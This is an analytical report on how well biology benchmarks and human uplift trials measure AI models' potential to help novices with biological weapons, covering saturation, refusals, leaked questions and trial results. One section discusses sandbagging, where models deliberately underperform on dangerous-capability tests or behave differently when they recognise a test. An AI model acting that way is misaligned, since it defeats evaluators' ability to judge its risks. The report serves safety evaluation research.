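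The newest models in Justen's study are now well over a year old, and the study covers only question sets. The available scores for newer models come from different testers, so they are better for judging how much room a benchmark has left than for ranking companies. In the table, GPT-5.5 means the pre-release version that SecureBio tested, which did not score highest on every test.

| Benchmark | Recent score | Expert baseline | Room below the maximum | Does it still separate models? |
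|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 90.0%, Grok 4.6 (xAI) | About 60% | Little | Hardly |
| LAB-Bench, practical questions | 80.7%, Grok 4.6 (xAI) | Differs by part | Some | Yes, at least xAI's last two models |
| VCT | 52.0%, GPT-5.5 (SecureBio) | 22.1% | A lot | Over a year, yes; between close rivals, uncertain |
| MBCT | 56.2%, GPT-5.5 (SecureBio) | 32.5% | A lot | Uncertain |
| HPCT | 64.7%, GPT-5.5 (SecureBio) | 31.0% | A fair amount | Hard to judge because of refusals |
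| World Class Biology | 53.2%, GPT-5.5 (SecureBio) | Individual specialists only | A lot | Yes, though refusals affect the order |

WMDP-Bio is the clearest case of saturation in every sense. The expert baseline in the table comes from AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, which reported WMDP scores of around 87% for OpenAI's o1 and 60% for human experts. Grok 4.5 later scored 90.9% and its successor 90.0%. With 1,273 questions, each of those scores has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the drop is within sampling error. The benchmark can still be used to identify weak models or test unlearning methods, but it barely distinguishes the strongest models from one another.

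LAB-Bench is not clearly saturated. Ho and Berg already considered it largely saturated in June 2025, yet Grok 4.5 scored 71.1% on xAI's selection of its practical questions and Grok 4.6 scored 80.7%. The selection covers protocols, sequences and cloning, so a low score in one area could lower the average even if models had nearly perfected another. Calling the whole benchmark saturated or unsaturated would hide such differences.

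On ABC-Bench, which tests AI agents, GPT-5.5 beat the median expert but did not set a new record on any of the three tasks. This is weak evidence of a plateau, because SecureBio found that the model reasoned well about biology but made simple mistakes with its tools, such as bad indentation in a script. Better tool use could raise the score without any improvement in its biological reasoning.

### How the format changes the result

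An expert baseline applies only to the format in which the experts took the test. A model that outscores experts on the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA might therefore not outscore them on the open-ended version, which OpenAI still included in its GPT-5.5 system card.

Open-ended questions do not always stay hard for long. Grok 4.5 scored 87.0% on xAI's open-ended ProtocolQA, which asks for the most important mistake in a protocol. It scored lower, 71.1%, on the multiple-choice LAB-Bench questions, although the two sets cover different material. Across the 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied, open-ended tests were about as saturated as those with fixed answers.

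Grok 4.6 scored 79.6% on the open-ended test, 7.4 points below its predecessor. xAI does not explain the drop. If the set has around 100 questions, the drop could easily be chance. It could also reflect a change in grading, since someone has to decide whether a free-text answer identifies the right mistake.

OpenAI has added a test called TroubleshootingBench, in which models must find and fix real errors in protocols written by experts, whereas the errors in ProtocolQA were planted. Two models' scores on the same questions can also differ because one used more computation to answer them. OpenAI's card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a life-science model, compares it with GPT-5.5 Pro, which can use roughly ten times as much computation, and OpenAI expected the Pro model to do better in some areas for that reason.

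### Refusals, wrong answer keys and leaked questions

Refusals can make models look as if they have stopped improving. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that some newer models score below older ones in the same family because developers have added safeguards that make them refuse risky biology tasks. SecureBio combines several benchmarks into a Bio Capabilities Index, and finds that the overall trend still rises even when refusals count against a model. On any single benchmark, though, flat scores could mean either that models are no more capable than before or that refusals are hiding an improvement.

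How a benchmark scores refusals can change how models rank. On World Class Biology, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 63.2%, GPT-5.4 57.2% and GPT-5.2 56.2% on the questions they answered, and each refused about 16% of the test. The pre-release GPT-5.5 refused 4.9% and scored 53.2%, the lowest of the four. If refusals count as wrong answers, the three older models drop to about 53%, 48% and 47% respectively, which puts GPT-5.5 close to GPT-5.2 Pro and ahead of the other two.

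How to score refusals depends on the purpose of the test. Counting them as failures shows how much help a user would get from that version of the model, while leaving them out gives a better idea of what the model knows. Removing safeguards before the test may prevent only some refusals. OpenAI turned off the biological content filter for SecureBio's assessment, but the model itself still refused some tasks.

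Errors in a benchmark's answer key lower the score at which it saturates. If 8% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that knows every correct answer will score about 92%, and scores will cluster there. Someone who assumes the maximum is 100% would conclude that the models still had something to learn. Akhtar and colleagues cite SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. OpenAI reported that many of the tasks models often failed on it had faulty tests that rejected working solutions. It also found that scores increasingly reflected what models had seen in training.

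Leaked questions raise scores because a model can learn the answers in training without gaining the ability the test is meant to measure. Suppose a model can answer half of the questions on its own and has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test. It will get that fifth right and half of the rest, scoring 60% instead of 50%. When several companies train on the same public web pages, their models' scores may all rise in this way and end up similar.

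It is hard to tell how much these flaws contribute to saturation in general. Akhtar and colleagues found documented problems, including leaks and wrong answers, in 40 of their 60 benchmarks. Those 40 were more saturated than the others, but they were also almost two years older on average, which gave models more time to improve and critics more time to find mistakes.

Errors in the answer key can help expose a leak, because a model that has memorised the test will repeat mistakes that a model that has learned the subject should not. A score higher than the key's error rate should allow is therefore a warning sign. For WMDP-Bio, a more direct check is to repeat Li and colleagues' comparison of the public questions with the withheld ones. If a current model scored 90% on the public set and much lower on the withheld one, memorisation would be a likely explanation.

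## What a high score shows and what it does not

Suppose a benchmark has none of these flaws, and a model really does answer virology questions better than virologists. AI Frontiers moves quickly from there to danger: models are approaching the level of a PhD virologist, and a PhD virologist could use that expertise to make a biological weapon. The argument is plausible, but it skips several steps between a correct answer and an attack. For a novice, the full argument needs five premises:

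1. The model answers the questions better than experts do.
2. The questions sample knowledge that attackers lack, and this lack is what holds them back.
3. A novice can draw that knowledge out of the model.
4. With that knowledge, the novice can do the physical work.
5. No other barrier then stops the novice.

A benchmark with a sound expert baseline directly tests only whether a model answers its questions better than experts do. On VCT, models now do, at least when each expert works alone. SecureBio reports the same pattern across its dashboard, where leading models' scores have passed the expert baselines and are still rising.

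Testing more models cannot settle whether the questions cover what attackers lack, because that depends on facts about attackers. The relevant evidence comes from the history of failed weapons programmes, interviews with virologists, and threat models, which are accounts of who might attack and how. Some sceptics think attackers mainly lack "somatic" tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by hand and that question sets miss. Ho and Berg reply that expert virologists do not seem to rank it far above other obstacles. They add that some tacit knowledge is not somatic, so a high VCT score should still matter to anyone who thinks tacit knowledge in general is what attackers lack.

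Researchers have to observe novices using a model to find out whether they can draw out its knowledge. Trials on written and computer tasks can show this, but VCT's single-turn, expert-written questions cannot. Laboratory trials are needed to test whether novices can then do the physical work. Chan and colleagues recommend separately measuring how well people find information, plan experiments, troubleshoot, carry out physical work and recover from failure. A combined score would hide the difference if someone improved a great deal at planning but not at all at handling cells.

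The remaining barriers include getting materials, finding a laboratory and avoiding detection. Evidence about them comes mainly from past cases and from people who know how suppliers and police work. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the international report found substantial uncertainty about how much models increase real-world risk, given the practical barriers to producing bioweapons.

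Someone can find every premise likely and still doubt the conclusion, because the argument needs all five to be true. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

But this calculation can also make the risk look too small. If very many people have access to a model, a success rate among novices too low for any trial to detect could still produce an attack. Some attackers may also have relevant experience or work with others.

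### Why a low score is stronger evidence

Ho and Berg wrote that poor results on these benchmarks would be a good sign that models add little risk, but that good results are "highly ambiguous". The skills the benchmarks test are plausibly necessary for giving a novice dangerous help, but they are not sufficient, so a model that has them may still be unable to give that help.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that before any testing there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, meaning that it could give a novice decisive help. A dangerous model would have a 99% chance of passing the test, and a harmless one would have an 80% chance, because it can answer questions well without being much use in practice.

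Imagine 1,000 such models. Of the 100 dangerous ones, 99 pass and 1 fails. Of the 900 harmless ones, 720 pass and 180 fail. The chance that a model is dangerous, given its result, is then:

- after a pass: 99/(99 + 720) ≈ 12%
- after a fail: 1/(1 + 180) ≈ 0.6%

Passing the benchmark raises the estimated probability that a model is dangerous only from 10% to about 12%, because dangerous models pass only about 1.24 times as often as harmless ones. That change is hardly worth reporting. Failing lowers the estimate from 10% to about 0.55%, because harmless models fail 20 times as often as dangerous ones.

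The starting estimate matters too, because a low score reduces earlier concern without eliminating it. If the estimate were 50% instead of 10%, a fail would still leave a chance of nearly 5%.

The next table keeps the 10% starting point and changes the test.

| Kind of test | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Estimate after a pass | Estimate after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
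| Moderately easy | 99% | 80% | 12% | 0.6% |
| Nearly every model passes | 99.9% | 99% | 10.1% | 1.1% |
| Every model passes | 100% | 100% | 10% | No model fails |
| Hard | 70% | 5% | 61% | 3.4% |

If every model passes, the test does not change the estimate. If fewer than one model in a hundred fails, a fail would still be informative, but the test rarely is. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) shows how this can happen with a real warning line. Its proposed line for hazardous biological knowledge draws partly on the expert baseline for WMDP-Bio, and most of the models it tested were over the line. That may justify more caution about models in general, but it does little to identify which of them call for the most caution.

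Developers usually report several benchmarks, but the results are not independent. A model with a broad knowledge of biology will tend to pass them all whether or not it could help a novice, so the second pass adds less evidence of danger than the first, and a tenth may add almost nothing. If the results were independent, ten passes on tests like the moderately easy one would raise the estimate from 10% to about 48%, so the actual increase should be smaller.

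A benchmark is also more than a single pass or fail. Researchers can examine the results on individual questions with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how difficult each question is and how able each model is. In a common version, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability

*P* = 1/(1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*))),

where *a* measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The information that the question gives about the model's ability is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*). This is highest when the model has an even chance of getting the answer right. At a 99% chance, the question gives only about 4% as much information, so it would take about 25 such questions to replace one well-matched question.

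*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), written for RAND, applied item response theory to biology benchmarks. Many of the tasks no longer provided useful information, but a set of hard ones still distinguished between models. Recent models had improved mostly on difficult tasks that, in theory, matter for real-world risk. A benchmark's overall score can therefore look saturated while models are still improving on a minority of its questions. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that this minority tends to shrink over time because models master the easy questions first.

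*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) notes that on tasks for AI agents, models may take quite different routes even when all of them succeed. Science questions often leave only a short record of the model's work, so there is probably more to learn from the records of a saturated agent benchmark than from those of a saturated question set.

### When a low score can rule a model out

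A rule-out is an argument that a model is too weak at a necessary skill to pose a given risk. In the example, it depends almost entirely on the assumption that a dangerous model passes 99% of the time. If a dangerous model passed only 90% of the time, and the pass rate for harmless models stayed the same, a fail would cut the estimated chance that the model is dangerous to about 5% instead of 0.6%. A convincing rule-out has to exclude three reasons a dangerous model might fail: the testers did not bring out its full ability, it underperformed on purpose, or the skill was not necessary after all.

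Full elicitation is hard to achieve. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's attempt before it released the weights of its model gpt-oss. Anyone who downloads a model can train it further, so OpenAI gave a copy extra training to bring out as much biological ability as it could. On one set of open-ended questions, the release version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the trained copy beat the expert baseline. The trained copy still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

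OpenAI also compared the copy with o3, which it had judged to be below its threshold for meaningful help to novices. The copy scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the rest. These results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. But on SecureBio's tests the copy did about as well as o3, and o3 had already outscored most virologists on VCT. OpenAI therefore had to rely on the model's weakness with protocols and on its earlier judgement of o3, because it could not argue that the model knew too little virology. Any mistake in the judgement of o3 would carry over to gpt-oss.

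Few tests involve this much effort. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes its own elicitation as low and warns that motivated attackers might get more out of the models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model can do, and concludes that current tests are generally insufficient to rule out a harmful capability.

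Refusals can make it hard even for skilled testers to measure what a model knows. Three PhD scientists at SecureBio spent about 22 hours questioning two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. Two of them had trouble establishing how much the models knew about their areas of virology because the models refused so often. Someone who mistook those refusals for ignorance could wrongly conclude that the models lacked dangerous capabilities.

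Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, is harder to exclude because the model appears to be trying. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), evaluators could not reliably tell deliberately underperforming models from normal ones, though further training on the test tasks restored the underperforming models' full performance. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, some current models can tell a test from ordinary use and behave differently in each.

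For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a model to check a random sample of 1,000 records from its dangerous-capability tests for sandbagging and refusals. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, a commentary on the system card, objects that such a check works only if models reveal what they are doing in their visible reasoning, and that they may not always do so. Anthropic also ran biology questions from LAB-Bench while suppressing the model's internal signs of recognising a test, because a model that holds back only when it recognises a test should then score higher.

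SecureBio warns that a developer could also suppress a model's performance on a dangerous-capability test while the model's underlying ability continued to grow.

It can also be hard to establish that a skill is necessary. A model's weakness at spotting errors in protocols is less reassuring if a novice could find a correct protocol, ask a better-trained friend or try again. A model that is weak in one area can still supply what a particular person lacks. For example, a model that can plan but not troubleshoot could still help someone who is good at hands-on lab work but bad at planning.

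Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) is an example of a rule-out. Meta tested its coding model, CWM, on knowledge benchmarks that included WMDP, VCT, MBCT and HPCT, and on its own private test. It concluded that releasing the model openly was unlikely to add to the risk of the biological and chemical catastrophes in its safety policy. Meta acknowledged that its tests covered knowledge and experimental design but not every ability that could help in the real world. That limitation matters more for an open release, because other people can keep improving the model and Meta cannot take it back.

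### SecureBio's defence of imperfect tests

If high scores prove little and low scores come with so many conditions, one might ask why anyone runs these benchmarks. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* answers by ranking four kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest:

1. Theoretical arguments, such as reasoning from the difficulties of past weapons programmes.
2. Evaluations of models on a computer, from multiple-choice questions to long tasks for AI agents.
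3. Laboratory studies of uplift in human participants.
4. Actual attacks, or near misses, in which AI helped.

Theoretical arguments take few resources to produce, and SecureBio credits them with drawing the first researchers and funding into the field. But they do not persuade sceptics and cannot show whether one model is more capable than another. SecureBio does not treat demonstrations, such as a striking conversation with a chatbot, as a separate level of evidence. It regards them mainly as a way to present stronger evidence.

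The case for evaluations is largely that they are cheaper than laboratory studies. Developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and running it on a new model costs a fraction of that. A laboratory study large enough to give a clear answer costs millions. SecureBio thinks safety researchers might manage one such study a year, but not one for every new model. It compares evaluations to test-tube studies in drug development, which are less convincing than clinical trials but help researchers decide what to test in them.

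SecureBio accepts that laboratory studies are better evidence than evaluations, but these studies can mislead too. A study with too few participants, too little time or the wrong task may miss a real effect. Critics can also reject a sound result because the participants did not match the attackers they worry about. For instance, a trial that finds uplift in novices may not interest someone who is mainly concerned about people with partial training.

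Results from laboratory studies also become outdated quickly. A reader of SecureBio's article pointed out that this is less of a problem when a study finds uplift, because a more capable later model can presumably provide it too. A finding of no uplift is less durable, since the next model might be capable enough to change it. On benchmarks, by contrast, a model's failure is more informative than its success.

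SecureBio's most promising proposal is to link benchmark results to laboratory studies. Doctors can often use a simple blood measurement to estimate whether a vaccine has protected someone, and SecureBio wants similar "correlates of uplift" for AI models. Researchers would record where participants in a laboratory study got stuck and whether the model helped them, then check whether the model's benchmark results predicted this. If they did, a few of these expensive studies could help researchers interpret many benchmarks. SecureBio admits that the link between scores and potential harm is still poorly understood, so the proposal is only a research plan for now.

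An actual attack would be the strongest evidence, but even that might not settle the question. SecureBio expects the first people who attack with the help of AI to be nearly capable of it already, with the model giving them a little help. Investigators would then have to work out whether the attackers would have succeeded without the model. The investigations of the 2001 anthrax letters and the attacks by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo took years, even without that complication.

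### Construct validity and the case for harder tests

The main objection to the benchmarks is that they lack construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what people use it to measure. VCT may measure virology troubleshooting very well, but critics worry about its use to judge whether a model could guide a novice to a working weapon, for which it is much less valid.

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that to show a model increases biological risk, researchers need a sound account of how it would do so and a robust way to test that account. They found neither in the literature at the time. Most studies examined access to information, which is usually an early step towards an attack. They knew of no empirical work connecting this access to the later stages, where an attacker needs materials, equipment and practised skill. They called for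 analysis of the whole chain and for experiments with clear controls and realistic conditions.

They also concluded that the models of 2024 posed no immediate risk. That conclusion is now mainly of historical interest. It was never very secure, because it relied partly on small trials that found no statistically significant uplift, and small trials can easily miss a real effect. The criticism of the methods has held up better. Models have improved a great deal since, but a higher score on the same kind of question still does not show whether a model can help with the later stages.

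SecureBio largely agrees with this criticism, but it differs more with Peppin and colleagues over what to do while the evidence is incomplete. Peppin and colleagues want better evidence before policymakers act on concerns about AI biorisk, and quote Carl Sagan's line that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence". SecureBio replies that waiting has a downside, and that wrongly clearing a dangerous model would be far worse than wrongly restricting a harmless one.

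This difference can affect the decision more than any test result. Suppose that missing a dangerous model would be *k* times as bad as putting unnecessary safeguards on a harmless one, and that the safeguards work. They are then worthwhile whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1/(1 + *k*). If *k* is 100, this threshold is about 1%. In the earlier example, the developer should then add safeguards at the starting estimate of 10% and at 12% after a pass, and could do without them only after a fail, at 0.6%. If *k* is 1,000, the threshold is about 0.1%, and the developer should add safeguards even after a fail. A pass would change the decision only if *k* were around 8, which is very low for something that might start a pandemic. People who accept the same score can therefore disagree about whether to add safeguards because they disagree about *k*.

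Harder tests can make a high score more informative, and Ho and Berg thought they might be needed to reduce the uncertainty meaningfully. In the table above, passing the hard test raises the estimate to 61%, because harmless models rarely pass it. But failing it is less reassuring than failing the moderately easy test, because 30% of dangerous models also fail the hard one. Developers therefore need moderately easy tests to clear weak models and hard ones to identify dangerous models. It would also help to agree in advance on what a pass would mean. Otherwise, each time a model passes, people can decide that the test was too easy and ask for another.

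Hard tests are difficult to build. *The Benchmark Ceiling* points out that their writers must work near the limit of human expertise and verify answers on which experts may disagree. A more realistic test may also have to resemble a specific threat more closely, in which case its writers may be able to share it only with a few trusted auditors.

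## Do novices with AI models do better on written and computer tasks?

Benchmarks test a model on its own, so measuring how much a model helps a person requires an uplift trial. In the most detailed such trial, novices with models from 2025 did much better than novices without them on most written and computer tasks, but often worse than the models alone. Two earlier trials with weaker models found no clear effect.

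### Two early trials of attack planning

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND exercise in which twelve teams of three planned attacks on behalf of fictional groups. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two AI models from the summer of 2023. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. Experts in biology and security then rated the plans on a nine-point scale. Teams with a model averaged 3.30 and the others 3.52, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.64).

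Twelve teams are too few to rule out a modest benefit. RAND's test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to about 0.8 points better. One of the two models refused many detailed questions, which sent its users back to search engines, so the result reflects the model's safeguards as well as its knowledge. Most teams included someone with biology experience. RAND added two teams that had a model but no such experience, and their plans ranked last and third from last among the 15 in the full exercise.

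OpenAI's trial, described in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), had more participants but much shorter tasks. It recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, and gave half of them GPT-4 as well as the internet. On a ten-point accuracy scale, GPT-4 raised the biologists' average by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons, though OpenAI noted that a test of total accuracy alone would have been significant. The biologists used a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse requests, while the students used the ordinary one, so the biologists' larger gain could be due to their expertise or to the missing safeguards.

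Walsh (2024) argued at the time that nobody should treat these findings as conclusive. Anthropic's later planning trials found notable uplift, as did a broader study by SecureBio and Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers.

### How the Scale AI and SecureBio study worked

Zhang and colleagues defined novices as people with little to no experience of complex biological experiments, and recruited two groups of them. The first group had 10 people, with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology, who worked through question sets over two months. Each person alternated between tasks with models and with only the internet, so differences in general ability should largely cancel out. The second group had 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and some Python experience. They did the longer programming and design tasks, usually one each, and the researchers randomly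 assigned each person to work with or without models.

Participants in the assisted condition could use several models and compare their answers. The main models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, from about halfway through, Claude Opus 4. These participants could also request a detailed report from Google's Deep Research tool once an hour. Participants in the control condition used ordinary web searches and had to avoid AI summaries in the results. Everyone recorded a best guess and a confidence rating every half hour, and could stop early if they were no longer making progress.

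The eight task sets were SecureBio's VCT, HPCT, MBCT, World Class Biology and ABC-Bench; FutureHouse's LAB-Bench; Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions; and Long-Form Virology, a six-part design problem.

| Task set | Number of tasks | Time limit per task | People per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Form Virology | 1 | 13 hours | 15 |
| ABC-Bench | 3 | 5 hours | 15 |
| World Class Biology | 20 | 6 hours | 2 |
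| VCT | 60 | 1.5 hours | 2 |
| HPCT | 40 | 1.5 hours | 2 |
| MBCT | 40 | 1.5 hours | 2 |
| LAB-Bench | 28 | 1.5 hours | 2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 18 | 4 hours | 1 |

### How much the models helped

Novices with models did better than the controls on seven of the eight sets. Overall, they were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% for the controls and just over 17% for the novices with models.

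Those two percentages differ by a factor of about 3.5, not 4.16. The 4.16 is probably a ratio of odds, since Zhang and colleagues label the interval as an odds-ratio interval. The odds of a correct answer are *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is its probability. At 5% the odds are 0.053 and at 17.5% they are 0.212, which is about four times as high. "Four times more accurate" is therefore a slight exaggeration.

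Any ratio also looks impressive when the control group scores close to zero. The absolute scores give a clearer picture:

| Task set | Internet only | With models | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 5.1% | 27.7% | +22.6 points | 5.4 |
| HPCT | 10.4% | 41.3% | +30.9 points | 4.0 |
| ABC-Bench, one DNA design task | 16.7% | 77.8% | +61.1 points | 4.7 |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 points | 0.9 |

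VCT has the highest ratio in the table but a smaller percentage-point gain than HPCT and the DNA design task. The assisted novices still got 72% of the VCT questions wrong. The control score is low partly because VCT excludes questions that a web search can answer. That score, 5.1%, represents roughly three correct answers out of about 60. One more correct answer in the control condition would have cut the ratio from 5.4 to about 4, but the difference only from 23 points to 21.

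The difference on VCT is still too large to dismiss as chance. If each condition produced 60 independent answers, the 95% confidence interval for the gain would run from about 10 to 35 percentage points. The uncertainty is greater than that because the answers came from only ten people, and someone who uses models well on one question will probably do so on the next.

The evidence that novices with models outperform experts is weaker. The novices scored higher than the experts on three of the four sets with an expert baseline, including VCT (27.7% against 22.2%) and HPCT (41.3% against 31.0%), but lower on MBCT (25.3% against 32.5%). On the same assumptions, the confidence interval for the novices' VCT score runs from about 16% to 39%, so their lead over the experts could be due to chance. They also had up to 90 minutes per question, while the experts had 15 to 30. The result does show that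 people with no training in virology can score about as well as a virologist working alone if they have models and more time.

### Where the models did not help

Novices with AI models did better than the controls on every set except Long-Form Virology, which allowed the most time. On that set they scored slightly lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues suspect the models did not help there because every participant received the key scientific paper. That would mean the models helped mostly with finding information, and added little once people had the right source.

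This explanation is plausible but hard to confirm with one task and about 15 people. The assisted group did better on one of the six parts and worse on three. The researchers also left a required section out of the instructions for the last part and had to drop three of its ten marking criteria.

The assisted group did very well on one of ABC-Bench's three tasks, but neither group scored any points on the most sensitive design task.

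Participants were also poor at judging when their answers were right. When assisted novices said they were 100% confident, they scored about 45% on average, compared with about 35% for equally confident controls. Someone who acted only on answers they felt certain about would still make many mistakes, and in the laboratory they could lose days of work before noticing one.

### How far to trust the result

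The participants knew whether they had a model, because there is no convincing placebo for one, and this could have made the gain look larger. The ten people who alternated between conditions knew what they were missing on the control tasks, and some wrote in their notes that a model would have made the work much easier. They could stop when they felt stuck, and most were paid by the hour with no bonus for correct answers. A real attacker limited to the internet might try harder.

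The participants may also have been better prepared than ordinary novices. Some had experience testing or prompting language models. The researchers relied on participants' own accounts of their backgrounds, and one participant in the control condition mentioned drawing on past laboratory work.

A few participants found questions from Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early. Access to the questions could raise scores in both conditions, so its effect on the gain is unclear. It does not affect VCT, HPCT or MBCT, whose answers are private.

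Claude Opus 4 became available midway through the study, but only 11% of participants used it, and the researchers found no significant effect on the results. A bigger limitation now is that all the models date from 2025. Newer models score higher on VCT, so novices might gain more from them, but this study cannot show how much.

The study also reports that 89.6% of assisted participants gave no indication of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a language model classified the participants' written notes, and people may have met refusals without mentioning them. The published percentages also fit a total of 77 cases, but the study had only 57 participants, so some people seem to have been counted more than once.

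### Why models alone often did better

On MBCT, models working alone scored 49.2%, while novices using models scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. A novice who had copied a good model's answer every time would have done better than the average participant.

The same seems to be true of VCT. OpenAI's o3, which the participants could use, had scored 43.8% on the full test, while the assisted novices scored 27.7% on their 60 questions. The comparison is rough because the questions were not all the same. But if it holds, a novice who started at 5.1% could have gained about 39 points by matching o3's score. The participants gained about 23, a little under 60% of that.

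One reason is that participants did not always trust the models. In 83.1% of cases they tried to check a model's output, and in 51.9% they expressed uncertainty about which model to believe. One person working on VCT described Claude and Gemini contradicting each other, and did further research to decide between them. A novice may not know enough to recognise the better answer, and Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Participants also did not know in advance which model was strongest on each set, so the best model is a demanding standard to compare them with.

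Assisted novices sometimes did as well as or better than the models alone. On HPCT, they scored 41.3% and the average model scored 41.1%, though refusals may have lowered the models' average, since Claude Opus 4 refuses most of that test. On Humanity's Last Exam, assisted novices scored 27.8%, ahead of the best model's 21.1%. This is not strong evidence that people can add something to a model's work, because the set was one of those with questions online. It was also very small, since five correct answers out of 18 would give 27.8%.

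A benchmark score is therefore a poor estimate of what a user gains, because people manage to use more of a model's ability on some task sets than on others. Assisted novices reached about half of the models' score on MBCT, about 70% on LAB-Bench and all of the average model's score on HPCT. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research group, likewise concluded that the risk depends on how people use a model as well as on what the model can do.

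The shortfall could be larger in practice. Participants could paste an expert's question into a model, while a novice with a failed experiment would have to work out what to ask. But it could also shrink as people learn when to rely on models, and someone doing real work can try a suggestion and tell the model if it fails.

Novices in a laboratory also have to carry out the advice by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a trial in which 5.2% of novices with models completed all the laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

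## Do novices with AI models do better in the laboratory?

Both figures come from the largest public trial of whether AI models help novices with hands-on biology. Active Site, a US research non-profit, ran it in the summer of 2025 with 153 participants. The percentages refer to three core tasks out of five, which together model the laboratory work of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Novices with models were no more likely than the control group to complete all three. They did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, though chance could explain most of those differences. A later study of their chat records found that the models often gave them wrong advice.

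### How the trial worked

Participants came to the laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The five tasks were pipetting (measuring tiny volumes of liquid), growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. The middle three formed the core sequence. The researchers used low-risk materials that were unrelated from one task to the next, so participants never worked with anything resembling a weapon.

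In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, each task came with a goal but no method. Participants had to find a procedure, pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. Staff gave them safety training but no technical help. They could make as many attempts as they liked and work on several tasks at once. The trial supplied the laboratory and everything in it, so it did not test whether a novice could set one up.

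The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available with about a quarter of the sessions left. They ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so refusals should have mattered less than they did in RAND's exercise. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning which group they were in.

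The control group could watch videos and read forums, but could not post questions or contact anyone for help. The researchers also blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. Four people in this group later reported using AI occasionally, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

Participants knew whether they had a model, but the staff who assessed their samples did not. The researchers registered the main outcome before the trial began. After it ended, they relaxed one criterion, cutting the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original amount, because participants had received only small quantities of a key material. They did this before they knew who was in which group, so the change should not have favoured either group. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of the funders and had a representative on the advisory board, but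 it had no authority over the design.

A novice in this trial was someone with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most participants were undergraduates, and half studied biological subjects. They averaged about 115 on a test of non-verbal reasoning, where the general average is 100, and people with higher scores were more likely to succeed at cell culture. The results therefore apply better to bright students with little laboratory experience than to the general public.

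### What the two groups achieved

Active Site's summary of the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, gives the completion rate for each task. The table compares these rates with the ones the researchers assumed when they decided how many people to recruit.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Assumed, internet only | Assumed, with models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | – | – |
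| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 53% | 58% |
| DNA assembly | 18% | 16% | 58.5% | 85.5% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 42% | 63% |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | – | – |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 18.8% | 40.4% |

Five people in the internet group completed the core sequence, compared with four in the group with models. Two more successes in the model group would have reversed the order. The model group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

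In the internet group, nine people produced enough virus, and five of them had also assembled the DNA. In the group with models, 14 produced enough virus, but only four of them had also assembled the DNA. The group with models therefore did better at the last core task, but fewer of its members completed the whole sequence. With counts this small, that could easily be luck.

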